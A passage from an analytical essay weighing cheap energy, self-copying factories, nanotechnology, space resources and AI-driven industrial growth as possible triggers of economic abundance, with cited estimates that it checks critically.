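Some economists' research supports Hall's explanation of the 1970s. NBER's *The Productivity Slowdown of the 1970s* (2005) summarizes a study by William Nordhaus, who compared American industries before and after 1973. The industries that the energy crises hit hardest, such as pipelines, electric utilities and air transport, accounted for about two thirds of the productivity slowdown. Michael Bruno compared ten industrial countries and found that higher energy and raw material prices explained about 60% of the slowdown in manufacturing.

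These studies blame high prices, however, which can slow an economy and flatten its energy use at the same time, without any cultural revolt against energy. Econbrowser's *How high do oil prices have to rise before demand actually falls?* describes an episode around 1980 in which the oil price rose by 86% and consumption fell by 26%, partly because of a recession.

Wealth may also be a reason energy use leveled off. A household with a warm house and two cars needs a third car less than it needed the first. Hall told Schechtman that people had become comfortable and no longer needed progress to get them there. If he is right, earlier growth partly caused the leveling off.

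The timing doesn't fit very well either. Nordhaus found a larger slowdown in productivity that began in the early 1900s, just after energy use per person had started its steepest climb. Productivity growth then recovered in the late 1990s, when energy per person was flat or falling.

It is also unclear how expensive energy hurt productivity. One theory is that it made existing machines obsolete. *Energy Obsolescence and the Productivity Slowdown* tests this with the prices of used machine tools and construction equipment, which should have dropped if the theory were right. Prices did not generally drop, and used construction equipment, the more energy-intensive of the two, tended to become more expensive after 1973. Advisor Perspectives' *How the 1970s Changed the U.S. Economy* (2020) proposes instead that inventors could no longer count on cheap, portable energy and so worked on different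 inventions. This explanation is close to Hall's view, and used equipment prices would not reveal such an effect.

Expensive energy probably caused a good part of the slowdown, but very cheap energy wouldn't necessarily cause an equally large boom. A factory that loses half its electricity has to leave machines idle, but if its supply doubles, it can't use the extra electricity until it has more machines.

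### Energy as the measure of everything

Some theories measure civilizations by their energy use. The anthropologist Leslie White argued in the 1940s that a culture advances as it harnesses more energy per person or as its tools use that energy more efficiently. He considered farming an energy revolution because crops and livestock capture sunlight for human use. In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev sorted possible alien civilizations into three types by how much power they used. The first used about as much as humanity did then, the second used the whole output of a star, and the third used that of a galaxy.

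Kardashev was asking which civilizations could send detectable radio signals, and his scale does not explain why a society would move up it. The scale also suggests a slow transition. Carl Sagan later set the first level at 10¹⁶ watts, around 500 times what humanity uses now, which would take about 90 years to reach at 7% annual growth. White did offer a cause, and he was wise to include efficiency, because energy use per person alone would rank the United States as more advanced in 1979 than it is today.

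Ayres and Warr (2005), in *Accounting for growth*, turned White's combination of energy and efficiency into something economists could test. Not all energy can do work. The ocean contains an enormous amount of heat, but a ship can't run on it, because an engine needs a difference in temperature. Ayres and Warr estimated how much energy the American economy took in that could do work, and multiplied it by the efficiency of its engines, furnaces and motors. They called the result useful work, and added it to the usual account of economic growth:

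growth of output = a × growth of capital + b × growth of labor + c × growth of useful work + unexplained progress

The weights a, b and c add up to 1, and the argument is mostly about c, the weight on energy. Standard theory sets c equal to energy's share of costs, because firms keep buying energy until the last unit earns only what it costs. Kümmel, Ayres and Lindenberger put that share at about 5% in *Thermodynamic Laws, Economic Methods and the Productive Power of Energy*, so a 10% increase in energy would raise output by about 0.5%. But the BioPhysical Economics Institute's *Thermodynamics of Economic Growth* reports that Kümmel, Ayres and others estimate c at 0.3 to 0.4, in which case the same increase would raise output by 3% to 4%.

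They argue that energy's share of costs can be misleading because labor and capital can't produce anything without energy. A steel mill can't replace its electricity with extra workers, so it can't adjust its purchases as freely as the standard theory assumes. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Energy, Money and Industrial Civilisation*, Robert Ayres adds that recessions have followed every spike in the oil price since 1973, which would be odd if energy mattered only as much as its share of costs suggests.

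Ayres and Warr still needed a large term for unexplained progress when they put raw energy in the equation. When they replaced it with useful work, the equation reproduced American growth from 1900 to the mid-1970s almost exactly, with hardly any need for that term. The fit has been somewhat worse since then, and they suspect that information technology has become an additional input.

I would read less into the fit than its supporters do, partly because much of the "progress" is now counted as useful work. When engineers design a turbine that gets twice as much work from a ton of coal, useful work doubles, but the cause is an invention. Ayres and Warr also acknowledge that growth and energy use would rise together whichever caused the other. They favor a feedback loop in which cheap energy lowers prices, lower prices raise demand and wages, and higher wages encourage firms to replace workers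 with machines, which makes energy cheaper again through scale and experience. This loop plausibly drives industrial growth, but it has been running for two centuries, so it doesn't explain why growth would suddenly become much faster.

Even a large c has modest implications. If c is 0.35, ten times as much useful work would multiply output by about 2.2 with the same capital and labor. This very large gain would happen only once. To add ten percentage points to annual growth, useful work would have to grow by almost 30% a year.

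### Too cheap to meter

Nuclear power is the best test so far of what happens when a far more energy-dense fuel becomes available. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said that the next generation would have "electrical energy too cheap to meter". Vernon and Dourado's *Energy Superabundance* quotes the rest of the sentence, in which he also expected famine to end, travel to become effortless and people to live far longer. He was predicting a new kind of society a year before von Neumann did.

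The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating objected at the time that fuel was a relatively small part of electricity bills, as IAEE Energy Forum (2019) recounts. Even if fuel were free, customers would still have to pay for the power station and the wires. Hall himself stresses that uranium costs almost nothing per kilowatt-hour, so nearly all the savings have to come from cheaper reactors.

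In the 1950s and 1960s, the cost of reactors fell by about 25% with each doubling of capacity. Seven more doublings at that rate would have cut it by 87%. Instead, costs rose steeply. The Astral Codex Ten review dates the increase to 1977, when President Carter created the Department of Energy, but the trouble had started earlier. After a court ruling in 1971, the Atomic Energy Commission suspended licensing for 18 months while it wrote new rules. According to a source in Bayesian Investor's *Where Is My Flying Car?* (2018), construction times grew from 7 years in 1971 to 12 in 1980, which roughly doubled the final cost of a plant.

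The reviewer at Bayesian Investor looked for a technical reason but couldn't find anyone who had proposed one. He concluded that the causes were mostly political, but was unsure whether to blame environmentalists, weak competition or lobbying by industries such as coal. Hall is probably right that better policy would have produced much cheaper nuclear power.

Abundant energy might not produce a different society. France built reactors quickly in the 1970s and 1980s and has since drawn most of its electricity from them. It got cleaner air and a large electricity surplus to export, but French life did not diverge much from life in Germany or Italy. The test is imperfect because French electricity was never close to free, but it does show that a country can replace its main source of electricity within about twenty years and remain recognizably the same.

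### Solar, batteries and fusion

Solar power has come closer than nuclear power to fulfilling Strauss's promise. The International Renewable Energy Agency put the average cost of electricity from new large solar farms at 4.3 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2024, about 90% less than in 2010, which means the cost halved roughly every four years. Most people didn't notice the fall, steep as it was.

Solar farms produce nothing at night, so the price at noon is only part of the cost of a reliable supply. Batteries are closing this gap. In its December 2025 survey, the research firm BloombergNEF found that lithium-ion battery packs cost an average of $108 per kilowatt-hour of capacity, and packs for stationary storage cost $70. At that price, a stationary pack that charges and discharges every day for 15 years adds about 1.3 cents to each kilowatt-hour it stores, before interest, installation and losses.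 Long, dark winters are harder to cover, because a battery used once a year spreads its cost over very few kilowatt-hours.

New nuclear plants remain expensive. The investment bank Lazard estimated in June 2025 that electricity from a new American reactor would cost 14 to 22 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 4 to 8 cents from a large solar farm without subsidies.

Fusion is further behind. In 2025 the National Ignition Facility, a US government laboratory in California, got 8.6 megajoules of fusion energy from a laser pulse of about 2.1 megajoules. But the lasers draw around 300 megajoules from the grid per shot. A commercial fusion plant would also face the objection from Cleveland, because its fuel would cost next to nothing but its customers would still have to pay for the machine.

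The amount of solar power, rather than its price, is the trend that looks most like a break. The energy think tank Ember found that solar generation grew by 29% in 2024 and by 31% in the first half of 2025, when it supplied 8.8% of the world's electricity. At 29% a year, solar generation doubles in less than three years and would match all the electricity the world uses now within about ten. If all useful work grew at that rate, it would add ten percentage points to economic growth in the example above.

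Solar power has not yet sharply increased the total energy supply, because it is still a small part of the total and much of it replaces coal and gas. To do so, it would have to keep growing at the same pace after replacing them, and people would need uses for the extra power and places to put the panels. Legal Planet's *Too Cheap to Meter?* (2026) criticizes the writer Matt Yglesias for dismissing objections to one very large solar project that would destroy a forest. A transformation is still possible, but prices and quantities so far don't suggest a sudden one.

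AI could supply some of the missing demand. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centers used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world total, and expected this to reach about 945 by 2030, just under 3%. AI accounts for only part of this use but much of its growth. The effect is far larger in the United States, where the agency expected data centers to cause nearly half of the increase in electricity demand by 2030. If American energy use starts climbing again after fifty years, AI will be one of the main reasons.

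Cheaper electricity would do less for AI than these figures suggest. Suppose an AI chip costs $30,000, lasts five years and draws 1.4 kilowatts including its cooling. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs about $980 a year, while the chip costs $6,000 a year. Free electricity would cut the combined bill by only 14%. A company in this position would pay double for power this year, and would gain little from a lower price if the power station won't be ready until 2032.

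## The case for abundant manufacturing and materials as the trigger

Very cheap energy requires very cheap reactors and solar farms, and the most direct way to make machines cheap is to have them build one another. An ordinary truck factory makes about the same number of trucks each year, but a factory that makes factories can double its output repeatedly. People who expect abundance to arrive before AI usually have something like this in mind.

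Industry as a whole can already reproduce itself. Freitas and Zachary (1981) point out that the world's machines can together make every kind of machine. But the world economy takes a decade or two to double and needs billions of people to run it. The manufacturing case is that engineers could build a much smaller system with the same ability that doubles in a year, or in a few days, and needs hardly any people.

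### Von Neumann's copying machine

It isn't obvious that a machine can copy itself. To build a copy, it seems to need a complete description of itself. But the description is part of the machine, so it would have to include a description of itself, and so on forever.

Von Neumann worked out how a machine could copy itself without its instructions having to describe themselves. He imagined a machine floating in a "sea" of spare parts, with an arm and a tape of instructions. It picks up a part, checks whether the tape lists it, and throws it back if not. Eventually it has found and joined all the parts of a second machine, whose tape is blank. It then copies its own tape onto the blank one and switches the new machine on. This works because the machine uses the tape first as instructions to follow and then as a string of symbols to copy. Living cells use DNA in much the same way.

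Von Neumann never worked this version out in detail. According to *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), he seems to have found it mathematically inelegant, and it might not have convinced a determined skeptic. Ulam suggested an imaginary checkerboard instead. On von Neumann's board, each square is in one of 29 states and changes according to its own state and those of its four neighbors. He proved that patterns on this board could act as a general-purpose computer and as a constructor that builds any machine made from a fixed set of parts, including itself.

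The proof answers the logical objection, but von Neumann's machine is supplied with ready-made parts. How hard it is to copy something depends on how much the surroundings provide. A robot that only had to insert a fuse into an otherwise finished copy of itself would be reproducing in a sense, but only trivially. A useful self-copying factory has to make its parts from raw materials such as rock.

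### NASA's lunar factory

In 1979 a NASA working group compared two ways of making a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, starting with 100 tons of equipment. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reports that the job would have taken 6,000 years with ordinary machinery and less than 20 with machinery that copied itself. The following summer Robert Frosch, the head of NASA, urged a study group in California to take self-copying machinery seriously, and four of its members formed a separate team to design a factory.

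Freitas and Zachary's "seed" would weigh 100 tons, very roughly the cargo of four Apollo missions, and would unfold into a disk 120 meters across. Robots would melt lunar soil into paving slabs and dig up more soil. A chemical plant would separate it into useful elements, and other machines would cast, cut and assemble the parts. The factory would also build its own power supply, a roof of solar cells that would expand as the factory grew. Freitas and Zachary assumed that a seed could make its own weight in a year. They calculated that after 18 years of uninterrupted growth, the factory would produce more than 4 billion tons a year, about as much as all human industry at the time.

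The figure of 4 billion tons a year depends on the optimistic assumption that every new machine helps build the next ones as soon as it is finished, so that capacity doubles in a little over eight months. If each factory instead took twelve months to build one copy of itself, after a first year of setting up, there would be 131,072 factories after 18 years, making about 13 million tons a year, or roughly 1/300 as much.

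A bigger problem is achieving what the designers called closure, the factory's ability to make everything it needs to build itself. Studies of simpler space factories had estimated that 90% to 96% closure was achievable. Earth would have to supply the rest, such as microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments, which engineers called "vitamin parts".

A factory that makes all of its own parts can grow without deliveries, but one that makes only 96% of itself can grow only as fast as its supply of the remaining "vitamin parts." Each ton of these parts allows 25 tons of machinery, so building 4 billion tons of machinery in a year would take 160 million tons of parts, all sent from Earth by rocket. A ton of parts would support 100 tons of machinery if the factory made 99% of itself, and 1,000 tons if it made 99.9%, but deliveries would still limit its growth.

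### Who runs the factory

In principle, a factory doesn't need anything close to AI to copy itself. Von Neumann's machine follows the instructions on its tape without understanding them, and bacteria multiply without thinking. But bacteria have had billions of years of trial and error to adapt to their surroundings, and von Neumann's machine has a plentiful supply of perfect spare parts.

A lunar factory would have neither. Freitas and Gilbreath wanted its machines to find their own materials, decide when to copy themselves, build new power sources, repair one another, and detect when one machine was endangering the whole system. Nobody could foresee everything that might go wrong, so the designers would have to give the machines goals and some ability to solve problems. A machine able to reproduce in unstructured surroundings would probably also have to rewrite some of its own programs.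 Such a machine comes close to being AI, even if it never holds a conversation. Robots on Ceres would need considerable ability even if they only had to find materials, build copies of themselves and correct their own errors.

People could run the factory instead. Freitas and Zachary considered having workers on Earth operate the machines by remote control or supervise a computer that handled the routine work, and even having a crew live on site. Any of these might work for one factory. But if each 100-ton seed needs one supervisor, an output of 4 billion tons a year needs 40 million supervisors, and the next doubling needs another 40 million. The supply of people then limits growth, as it does in the ordinary economy.

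Better automation can let a limited number of workers produce much more. In 1980 the Japanese company Fujitsu Fanuc planned a plant where robots would make robots, with 100 staff and an output of $70 million in its first year. It expected to more than quadruple output to $300 million within five years, but it would still have to double its staff to 200.

Some of the requirements are now easy to meet. The designers estimated that a full description of the seed would take 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which now fits on a cheap memory stick. It is harder to write instructions that still work when something goes wrong, such as a bearing jamming.

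### How molecular manufacturing is meant to work

Drexler's atomically precise manufacturing (APM) would make the control problem easier by putting production inside a sealed box. The raw materials would be something like von Neumann's sea of spare parts, because they are simple molecules and molecules of the same kind are interchangeable. If designed correctly, the machinery could repeat the same motions billions of times without intelligence.

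Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler* (2015) describes a mature desktop "nanofactory". Like a 3D printer, it follows a design in a data file, but it builds from molecules made of common elements such as carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and silicon. Tiny devices carry the molecules and position reactive ones so that they bond where the design requires. If the molecules travel at 10 centimeters per second and sit a billionth of a meter apart, each device performs about 100 million reactions per second. Larger devices join the resulting blocks into bigger ones until the product is finished, and that product could be a set of parts for another nanofactory.

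Drexler expects small machines to work fast because their parts don't have far to move. If a machine shrinks to a thousandth of its length and its arms keep moving at the same speed, each motion takes a thousandth of the time, so the machine can process its own weight a thousand times as fast. In his 1992 technical book *Nanosystems*, Drexler argued that such production systems could double the capital stock in under 10,000 seconds (less than three hours).

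He expects low costs because the materials are common and the factories can build more factories. Freitas's *Economic Impact of the Personal Nanofactory* describes a hypothetical 10-kilogram machine that costs about $4,400 and makes a kilogram of goods per hour. If it runs half the time for ten years, its purchase price adds about 10 cents to the cost of each kilogram. Today, finished goods can cost far more than their raw materials. *Nanotechnology's spring* (Works in Progress, 2022) cites an estimate that advanced transistors cost $10 billion per kilogram, while silicon costs less than $2.

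Nobody can build a nanofactory with today's tools, so Drexler proposes getting there in stages. The first machines would be proteins or other biological molecules that assemble themselves in water. They would build stiffer machines, which would build stiffer ones still, until the last generation no longer needed water. Ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins, show that molecular machines can build useful molecules quickly. A human ribosome adds about two links per second to a protein chain, while a tabletop synthesizer needs two and a half minutes per link.

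### From one kilogram to a million tonnes

Suppose machinery can double its own mass every three days. A kilogram of it would grow to a million tonnes, or a billion kilograms, in about 30 doublings, which would take 90 days. At the *Nanosystems* speed, it would take three and a half days. *Book Review*, a summary of *Where Is My Flying Car?*, quotes J. Storrs Hall's even more optimistic claim that "a fairly conservative nanofactory design reproduces itself in an hour", which would shorten the time to 30 hours.

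The machinery can keep doubling only if feedstock, power and control grow as fast. In the last three days of the 90-day example, it must produce about 500,000 tonnes. Drexler thinks the energy needs would be on the same scale as for making metals from ore. Smelting aluminum takes about 15 kilowatt-hours per kilogram. At that rate, the final doubling would need about 100 gigawatts, the output of roughly a hundred large nuclear reactors, and the next would need 200. Unless the machines also build enough mines and power stations to double supply every three days, growth will slow to the rate of the slowest-growing input.

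Hall and Robert Freitas independently calculated that mature nanotechnology could rebuild the entire capital stock of the United States, including every building, road, bridge and aircraft, in a week. Works in Progress values that stock at roughly $80 trillion, so producing it weekly would mean a GDP of about $4 quadrillion a year, 160 times the current level. This calculation applies the same 160-fold increase to services such as haircuts and litigation, although manufacturing is only part of the economy.

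It would also take an enormous amount of energy. Even if the new buildings, roads and vehicles weighed only 30 tonnes per American, or 10 billion tonnes altogether, making them at 15 kilowatt-hours per kilogram would use more than five years of the world's electricity in one week. Better processes might need much less, but Hall's estimate is best read as a claim about how fast the machinery could work with unlimited power. Hall says that cheap nuclear power needs nanotechnology, but nanotechnology also seems to need cheap nuclear power.

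At one percent of the claimed speed, an economy could still replace all its physical capital in two years. That would easily qualify as a singularity-like transformation, so even an error that large in the estimate would not defeat the argument.

### The feasibility dispute

Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) summarizes their exchange, which ran from 2001 to 2003. Smalley argued that a machine could not place atoms one at a time because its "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky. He said that controlling a reaction would take about ten atoms of machinery, which would not fit in the space available, and that the atom being moved would stick to the tool. Drexler answered that around three atoms were enough, and that experimenters had already placed individual atoms.

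Drexler also complained that he had never proposed the machine Smalley was attacking, one that could build any possible object. *Engines of Creation*, his 1986 book, supports him, since it says that assemblers will not be able to build everything. But it also uses "universal assembler" in a section heading, so the misunderstanding was partly his own fault.

Rintamaki thinks Drexler won, which seems right in the narrow sense that Smalley hadn't proved APM impossible, but that doesn't mean APM would work. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) reviews the official assessments. In 2006, the US National Academies did not identify a specific technical flaw in Drexler's calculations, but concluded that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency of such systems. Depending on those numbers, a nanofactory could take three hours or thirty years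 to double. Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive in 2004, though it may have been criticizing an earlier and looser version of the idea.

The physicist Richard Jones accepts that soft, wet molecular machines can work, as they do in every living cell, but sees no clear way to get from them to hard, dry ones. Works in Progress similarly questions relying on nature as proof. Birds showed that heavy objects could fly, but successful aircraft don't flap their wings, and nanotechnology may also have hidden limits.

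Rintamaki, who wanted to run new experiments, found that the mathematics of *Nanosystems* held up well enough to be interesting but that very few people had tested it. The review divides the work into five milestones: forming chemical bonds by mechanical force, building a three-dimensional structure that way, making a motor, making an assembler, and making an object large enough to see. Experimenters have reached only the first. IBM researchers spelled "IBM" with 35 xenon atoms in 1990, and a Japanese group used a microscope tip to pick up and put down single silicon atoms in 2003. Much of the later work has been theoretical.

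Most practical work has gone in another direction. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024) reports that researchers are folding DNA into tiny boxes, gears and drug carriers, and building experimental electronics atom by atom. It describes scaling up as a huge barrier, because a larger structure has more places where something can go wrong.

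As of December 2026, ARIA's *Universal Fabricators*, a £50 million British government program, is funding eleven teams to make materials using proteins. Its targets include better optical fibers and magnets without rare-earth metals. Researchers can now design a single protein, but they still can't direct trillions of them to form a material large enough to hold. The program's director, Ivan Jayapurna, explains in *Universal Fabricator* that the program does not aim for atomic precision, and expects a success rate of about 1%. An American company, Aether Biomachines, makes a bolder claim, describing its AI-designed proteins as "molecular assemblers" that build materials one atom at a time. Its funding is very small for that goal, totaling $64 million according to Indian Chemical News' *Aether Biomachines raises $15M to power next industrial revolution with AI-designed proteins*.

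### Whether it would come suddenly

Drexler expects "a change as profound as the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding at Internet speeds". He reasons that once one nanofactory exists, it can make others, and they can all download the same designs.

Hanson's *My Critique Of Drexler* (2013) accepts that nature allows full nanotechnology, with costs close to those of energy and raw materials, but disputes that it will come suddenly. Hanson says Drexler's only argument for a sudden arrival is that people who already have nanotechnology could do many things quickly. Jet planes can circle the world in a day or two, yet the first country with any industry didn't get jet planes and conquer everyone else. A long series of partly capable machines lies between today's laboratories and a nanofactory, and society could adapt to each in turn. Hanson guessed that researchers had come 10% to 30% of the way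 since 1986 without speeding up, which would leave one to three centuries to go.

Hanson had examined the last step separately in *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios*. The first four scenarios progress from atomic precision alone to general-purpose factories, then factories in homes, then factories so cheap that they mostly stand idle. Only the fifth, in which a factory copies itself in much less than a year, gives its owner a large and sudden advantage. That advantage depends on how far self-copying lowers prices, so it would be small if cheap local factories had already brought most prices down to the cost of materials.

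This is a strong objection to a sudden invention, but production could still expand suddenly. Improving a factory from 90% to 96% closure raises the machinery it can build per ton of imported parts from 10 tons to 25. Going from 99% to 99.9% raises it from 100 tons to 1,000. Engineers could therefore make steady progress for decades and see most of the effect in the last few years. An attentive observer would see the expansion coming, as the experts Open Philanthropy consulted expected, but it could still be fast.

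Drexler still has to explain why feedstock, power and customers would keep pace with production. He also tends to assume that people would soon feel they had enough, which is a claim about society rather than chemistry.

### AI gets there first

Drexler used to put nanotechnology before AI, but he has largely reversed that order. In *Engines of Creation*, tiny machines explore the brain, engineers use the results to build faster electronic versions of it, and true AI follows. His recent article *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* puts AI first. In 1981 he had proposed designing proteins as the first step to molecular machinery, but the difficulty of protein design held up the field for forty years. AI systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, have removed that obstacle.

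He doesn't claim that the rest of the route will be quick. It still passes through several generations of materials and devices, and he writes that "design will again be the bottleneck, and AI will again set the pace". This concedes much of the case for AI as the trigger, but not all of it. AlphaFold can't run a company or do most people's jobs. If narrow tools like it led to a nanofactory before anyone had built more general AI, and society then changed beyond recognition, the trigger would be the nanofactory, with AI as a precondition.

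But Drexler, the best-known advocate of manufacturing abundance, no longer expects it to come first. He expects advances in robotics, production and automated research to have broadly similar effects without any nanotechnology, and concludes that "AI is pivotal; physical technologies are secondary." If he is right, the transformation will start before atomically precise manufacturing exists.

Forecasts support the same conclusion, although they are little more than educated guesses. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* reports 2022 estimates by Ben Snodin, then a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities. Snodin put the chance that advanced nanotechnology is possible at 20% to 70%, and the chance that it arrives by 2040 at 4% to 5%. The chance that it arrives by 2040 and before transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as farming or industry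 did, is only 1% to 2%.

The remaining 3% comes from multiplying a 16% chance of transformative AI by 2040, a 50% chance that nanotechnology is possible, and a 40% chance that AI then delivers it in time. So even in 2022, Snodin thought transformative AI was roughly ten times as likely to arrive by 2040 as nanotechnology was to arrive before it. Many people now expect AI much sooner. Raising the 16% to 60% and keeping the other two figures would give a 12% chance that nanotechnology follows AI by 2040. Earlier AI would also leave less time for nanotechnology to come first.

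Hanson's estimate of one to three centuries has the same weakness. One reader replied that it seemed about right for human researchers, but that machine intelligence could speed up progress considerably. 80,000 Hours agrees that automated research might greatly shorten the wait, and adds that such research would itself be transformative.

### Materials from space

The case for resource abundance is that mines and factories on the Moon or the asteroids would end scarcity on Earth. Frosch gave the best argument for it in a 1979 speech. He said that building an industry in space with ordinary machinery would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, because nearly everything would have to come from Earth. But if the machinery could copy itself using local materials and sunlight, 100 tons of it could grow within 20 years into an industry able to make 20 billion pounds of aluminum a year.

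That is about 9 million tonnes, or roughly an eighth of what the world smelts today. Three more doublings would match world output. A self-copying industry could keep growing for much longer in space than on Earth, where it would sooner or later run short of land and energy.

This is a good reason to think space could prolong a boom but a weak reason to think it could start one, because a higher limit on growth makes no difference until something starts growing. In Frosch's argument, all the growth comes from the machines, and the Moon is just where he chose to put them.

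Without self-copying factories, space industry looks much like ordinary industry, except that its workers must travel much farther. The National Space Society has published a design for a space factory that would use mostly lunar material and rotate its crew to and from Earth. The factory would produce about 100,000 tons a year, enough for one 10-gigawatt solar power satellite. Each satellite would add about 0.3% to the world's electricity supply, which is useful but less than solar farms on the ground already add every year.

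Settling space would be slower still. People can't double their numbers in much less than a generation, however much land they have, so settlers alone could not make an economy double every year or two. They would also need a lot of machinery to stay alive. Freitas and Gilbreath thought that supporting a large colony from Earth would be far too expensive. They expected that the colony would most likely depend on automated factories able to make almost as wide a range of goods as self-copying factories could.

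Frosch believed in 1979 that the necessary technology already existed and that engineers could build self-copying systems in about a decade. His own working group expected them only after long research into automation, robotics and machine intelligence. Frosch left with the change of administration in 1981, and his successors didn't fund the plan. Fabbaloo's *3D printing the key to the solar system* (2016) describes a later NASA paper on industrializing the solar system, again with robots and machines that print their own parts.

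## The case for AI and physical production acting together

Some writers think self-improving AI could provide the control that self-copying factories need, while the factories build the chips and power stations that the AI needs. They expect AI to take over the thinking first, and the factories it runs to then multiply until the whole physical economy has changed. This second stage is an *industrial explosion*, in which physical production grows rapidly because automated factories and robots build more of themselves.

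On this view, AI triggers the change, self-copying industry carries it into the physical world, and abundance results. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar set out this view in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they describe as a rough research note. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), by Damon Binder of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), contains the most detailed calculation. Binder uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost.

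### Why AI would come first

Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to master office work before factory work. AI research in particular involves a narrower range of tasks than physical labor and is done on a computer, which avoids physical problems such as jams and spills. It also produces documents and meeting notes that AI can learn from, whereas data on physical tasks is expensive to gather.

They expect the physical half to start later and grow more slowly. The computing power that a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and AI algorithms double in efficiency at least once a year, but they guess that robots will take one to four years to double in number. After training a capable model, a company can run millions of copies at once, but building its first million robots would take years even with a perfect design.

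Self-improvement is slower in physical industry than in software, but it can be more dependable. In the Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill argue that the case for self-improvement is stronger for physical industry. This fits Trammell and Korinek's finding that automating production raises growth more reliably than automating research does. Robots can build more robots without the new ideas that software needs to improve.

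J. Storrs Hall, who blames flat energy use for the lack of flying cars, also puts information first in his essay for the Foresight Institute, *Singularity, part 2*. He thinks each great jump in economic growth starts with a new way of handling information (the "ka"), and the physical economy then catches up (the "boom"). In his account, printing and science were the ka of the Industrial Revolution, and computers and the internet are the ka of the next jump. His main evidence is that the number of scientific papers doubled every 15 years from the 1700s on, about as fast as the industrial economy grew much later. Computing doubles roughly every year, so he expects the economy to eventually grow by 70% to 100% a year. He expects the shift to take about a decade, sometime between the 2020s and the 2040s.

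Hall admits that this is a wild guess, and his historical account is rather loose. For farming, he names writing and its forerunners as the ka, but writing appeared thousands of years after farming. Printing came about three centuries before the factories, and LISNews' *Information technology and economic change* notes that economists have struggled to find any effect of printing on productivity or income per person. If a ka can take three hundred years to produce its boom, it looks more like a condition than a trigger. AI could work faster because a computer can operate a machine directly, while a book has an effect only when someone who can build the machine reads it.

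### Three stages

In Davidson and Hadshar's first stage, people do physical work under AI's guidance. Workers wear cameras and microphones so that AI can advise them as they work, and AI also reorganizes factories and coordinates large projects. People who have lost office jobs to AI take up manual work. Davidson and Hadshar guess that individual workers would become about twice as productive and firms three times as productive, and that the manual workforce would double. Multiplying these gives 12, which they round to a tenfold increase in physical output.

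This seems too high. Doubling the number of workers doesn't double output if they have the same machines. The factor of three comes from comparing the top firms with the average, and AI could probably close only part of that gap. Binder looks at similar evidence in *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3*, one of the technical posts behind his article. In a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant near the top gets about 50% more output than the average plant from the same inputs. Management, research, computing and education account for about a third of the spread between good and bad plants, and the rest reflects things like location, pricing and measurement error. On those figures, better management would add less than 20% to output. But the first stage needs no robots, so it could begin as soon as the AI is good enough and people are willing to follow its instructions.

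In the second stage, robots gradually take over manual work from people, and the explosion itself begins once the factories no longer need people. It is enough for the factories together to be able to make everything they contain; no single robot has to be able to copy itself. Many early robots may be humanoid, because people designed today's tools and workplaces for human bodies, but later ones could take whatever shape works best.

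The third stage is nanotechnology. Because smaller machines can copy themselves faster, engineers would have a reason to keep shrinking them. Atomically precise manufacturing therefore appears at the end of a process that AI started, rather than as a separate trigger.

### How fast robots could double

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first doubling time in two ways. The first compares what factories produce with what they cost. They report that American manufacturing produced $2.6 billion of value in 2022 using $5.4 billion of physical capital. They must mean trillions, since a single advanced chip plant can cost more than $5.4 billion, and Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* puts the country's private plant and equipment at about $27 trillion. The error doesn't change the ratio, and at $2.6 trillion a year, manufacturing would take about two years to produce $5.4 trillion of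 new capital. Davidson and Hadshar think AI could get two to four times as much out of the same equipment, which would cut the doubling time to a year or less.

This estimate doesn't account for the other industries that factories rely on. A car plant uses electricity and steel, and a power station needs far more capital than a car plant for each dollar of output. If the factories double in number but the power stations don't, half of the factories will stand idle.

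The second estimate is of how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. Suppose it costs $100,000 to make, and a human manual worker earns $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, as well as the best people, would do the work of six average workers, worth $240,000 a year, and pay for itself in five months. But the price of a robot today includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it, and a robot population that keeps doubling would need new factories. Building a factory in weeks also costs far more than building it in a year or two. These corrections raise the estimate to between one and two years, though free planning and supervision by AI might halve that.

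Both methods therefore give about a year, though Davidson and Hadshar trust the second one less. They summarize the first doubling time as on the order of a year in the main text, but as "a few years" at the end of the appendix. The methods are too rough to rule out either figure.

Later doublings should be quicker, because goods usually get cheaper as industry makes more of them. Davidson and Hadshar think the number of robots would double between one and five times before the cost of a robot halved, which would also halve the doubling time. Suppose that takes three doublings, and each of the first three takes a year. The next three would take a year and a half in total, and the three after that nine months. Infinitely many doublings would fit into six years. This is Sandberg's equation with φ equal to about 1.33, and as usual, something else would take over before the number became infinite.

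Energy would probably become the main limit on the number of robots. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power about 100 trillion robots, if each used no more energy than a human body. That is more than 10,000 robots per person, and a billion times the number of humanoids built by 2025. Reaching it would take thirty doublings, and in the example above the last few would take less than a day each. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that the shortest realistic doubling time is days or weeks, since fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. All of this assumes that mines, power stations and everything else get cheaper as quickly as robots do.

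### Growth from a table of purchases

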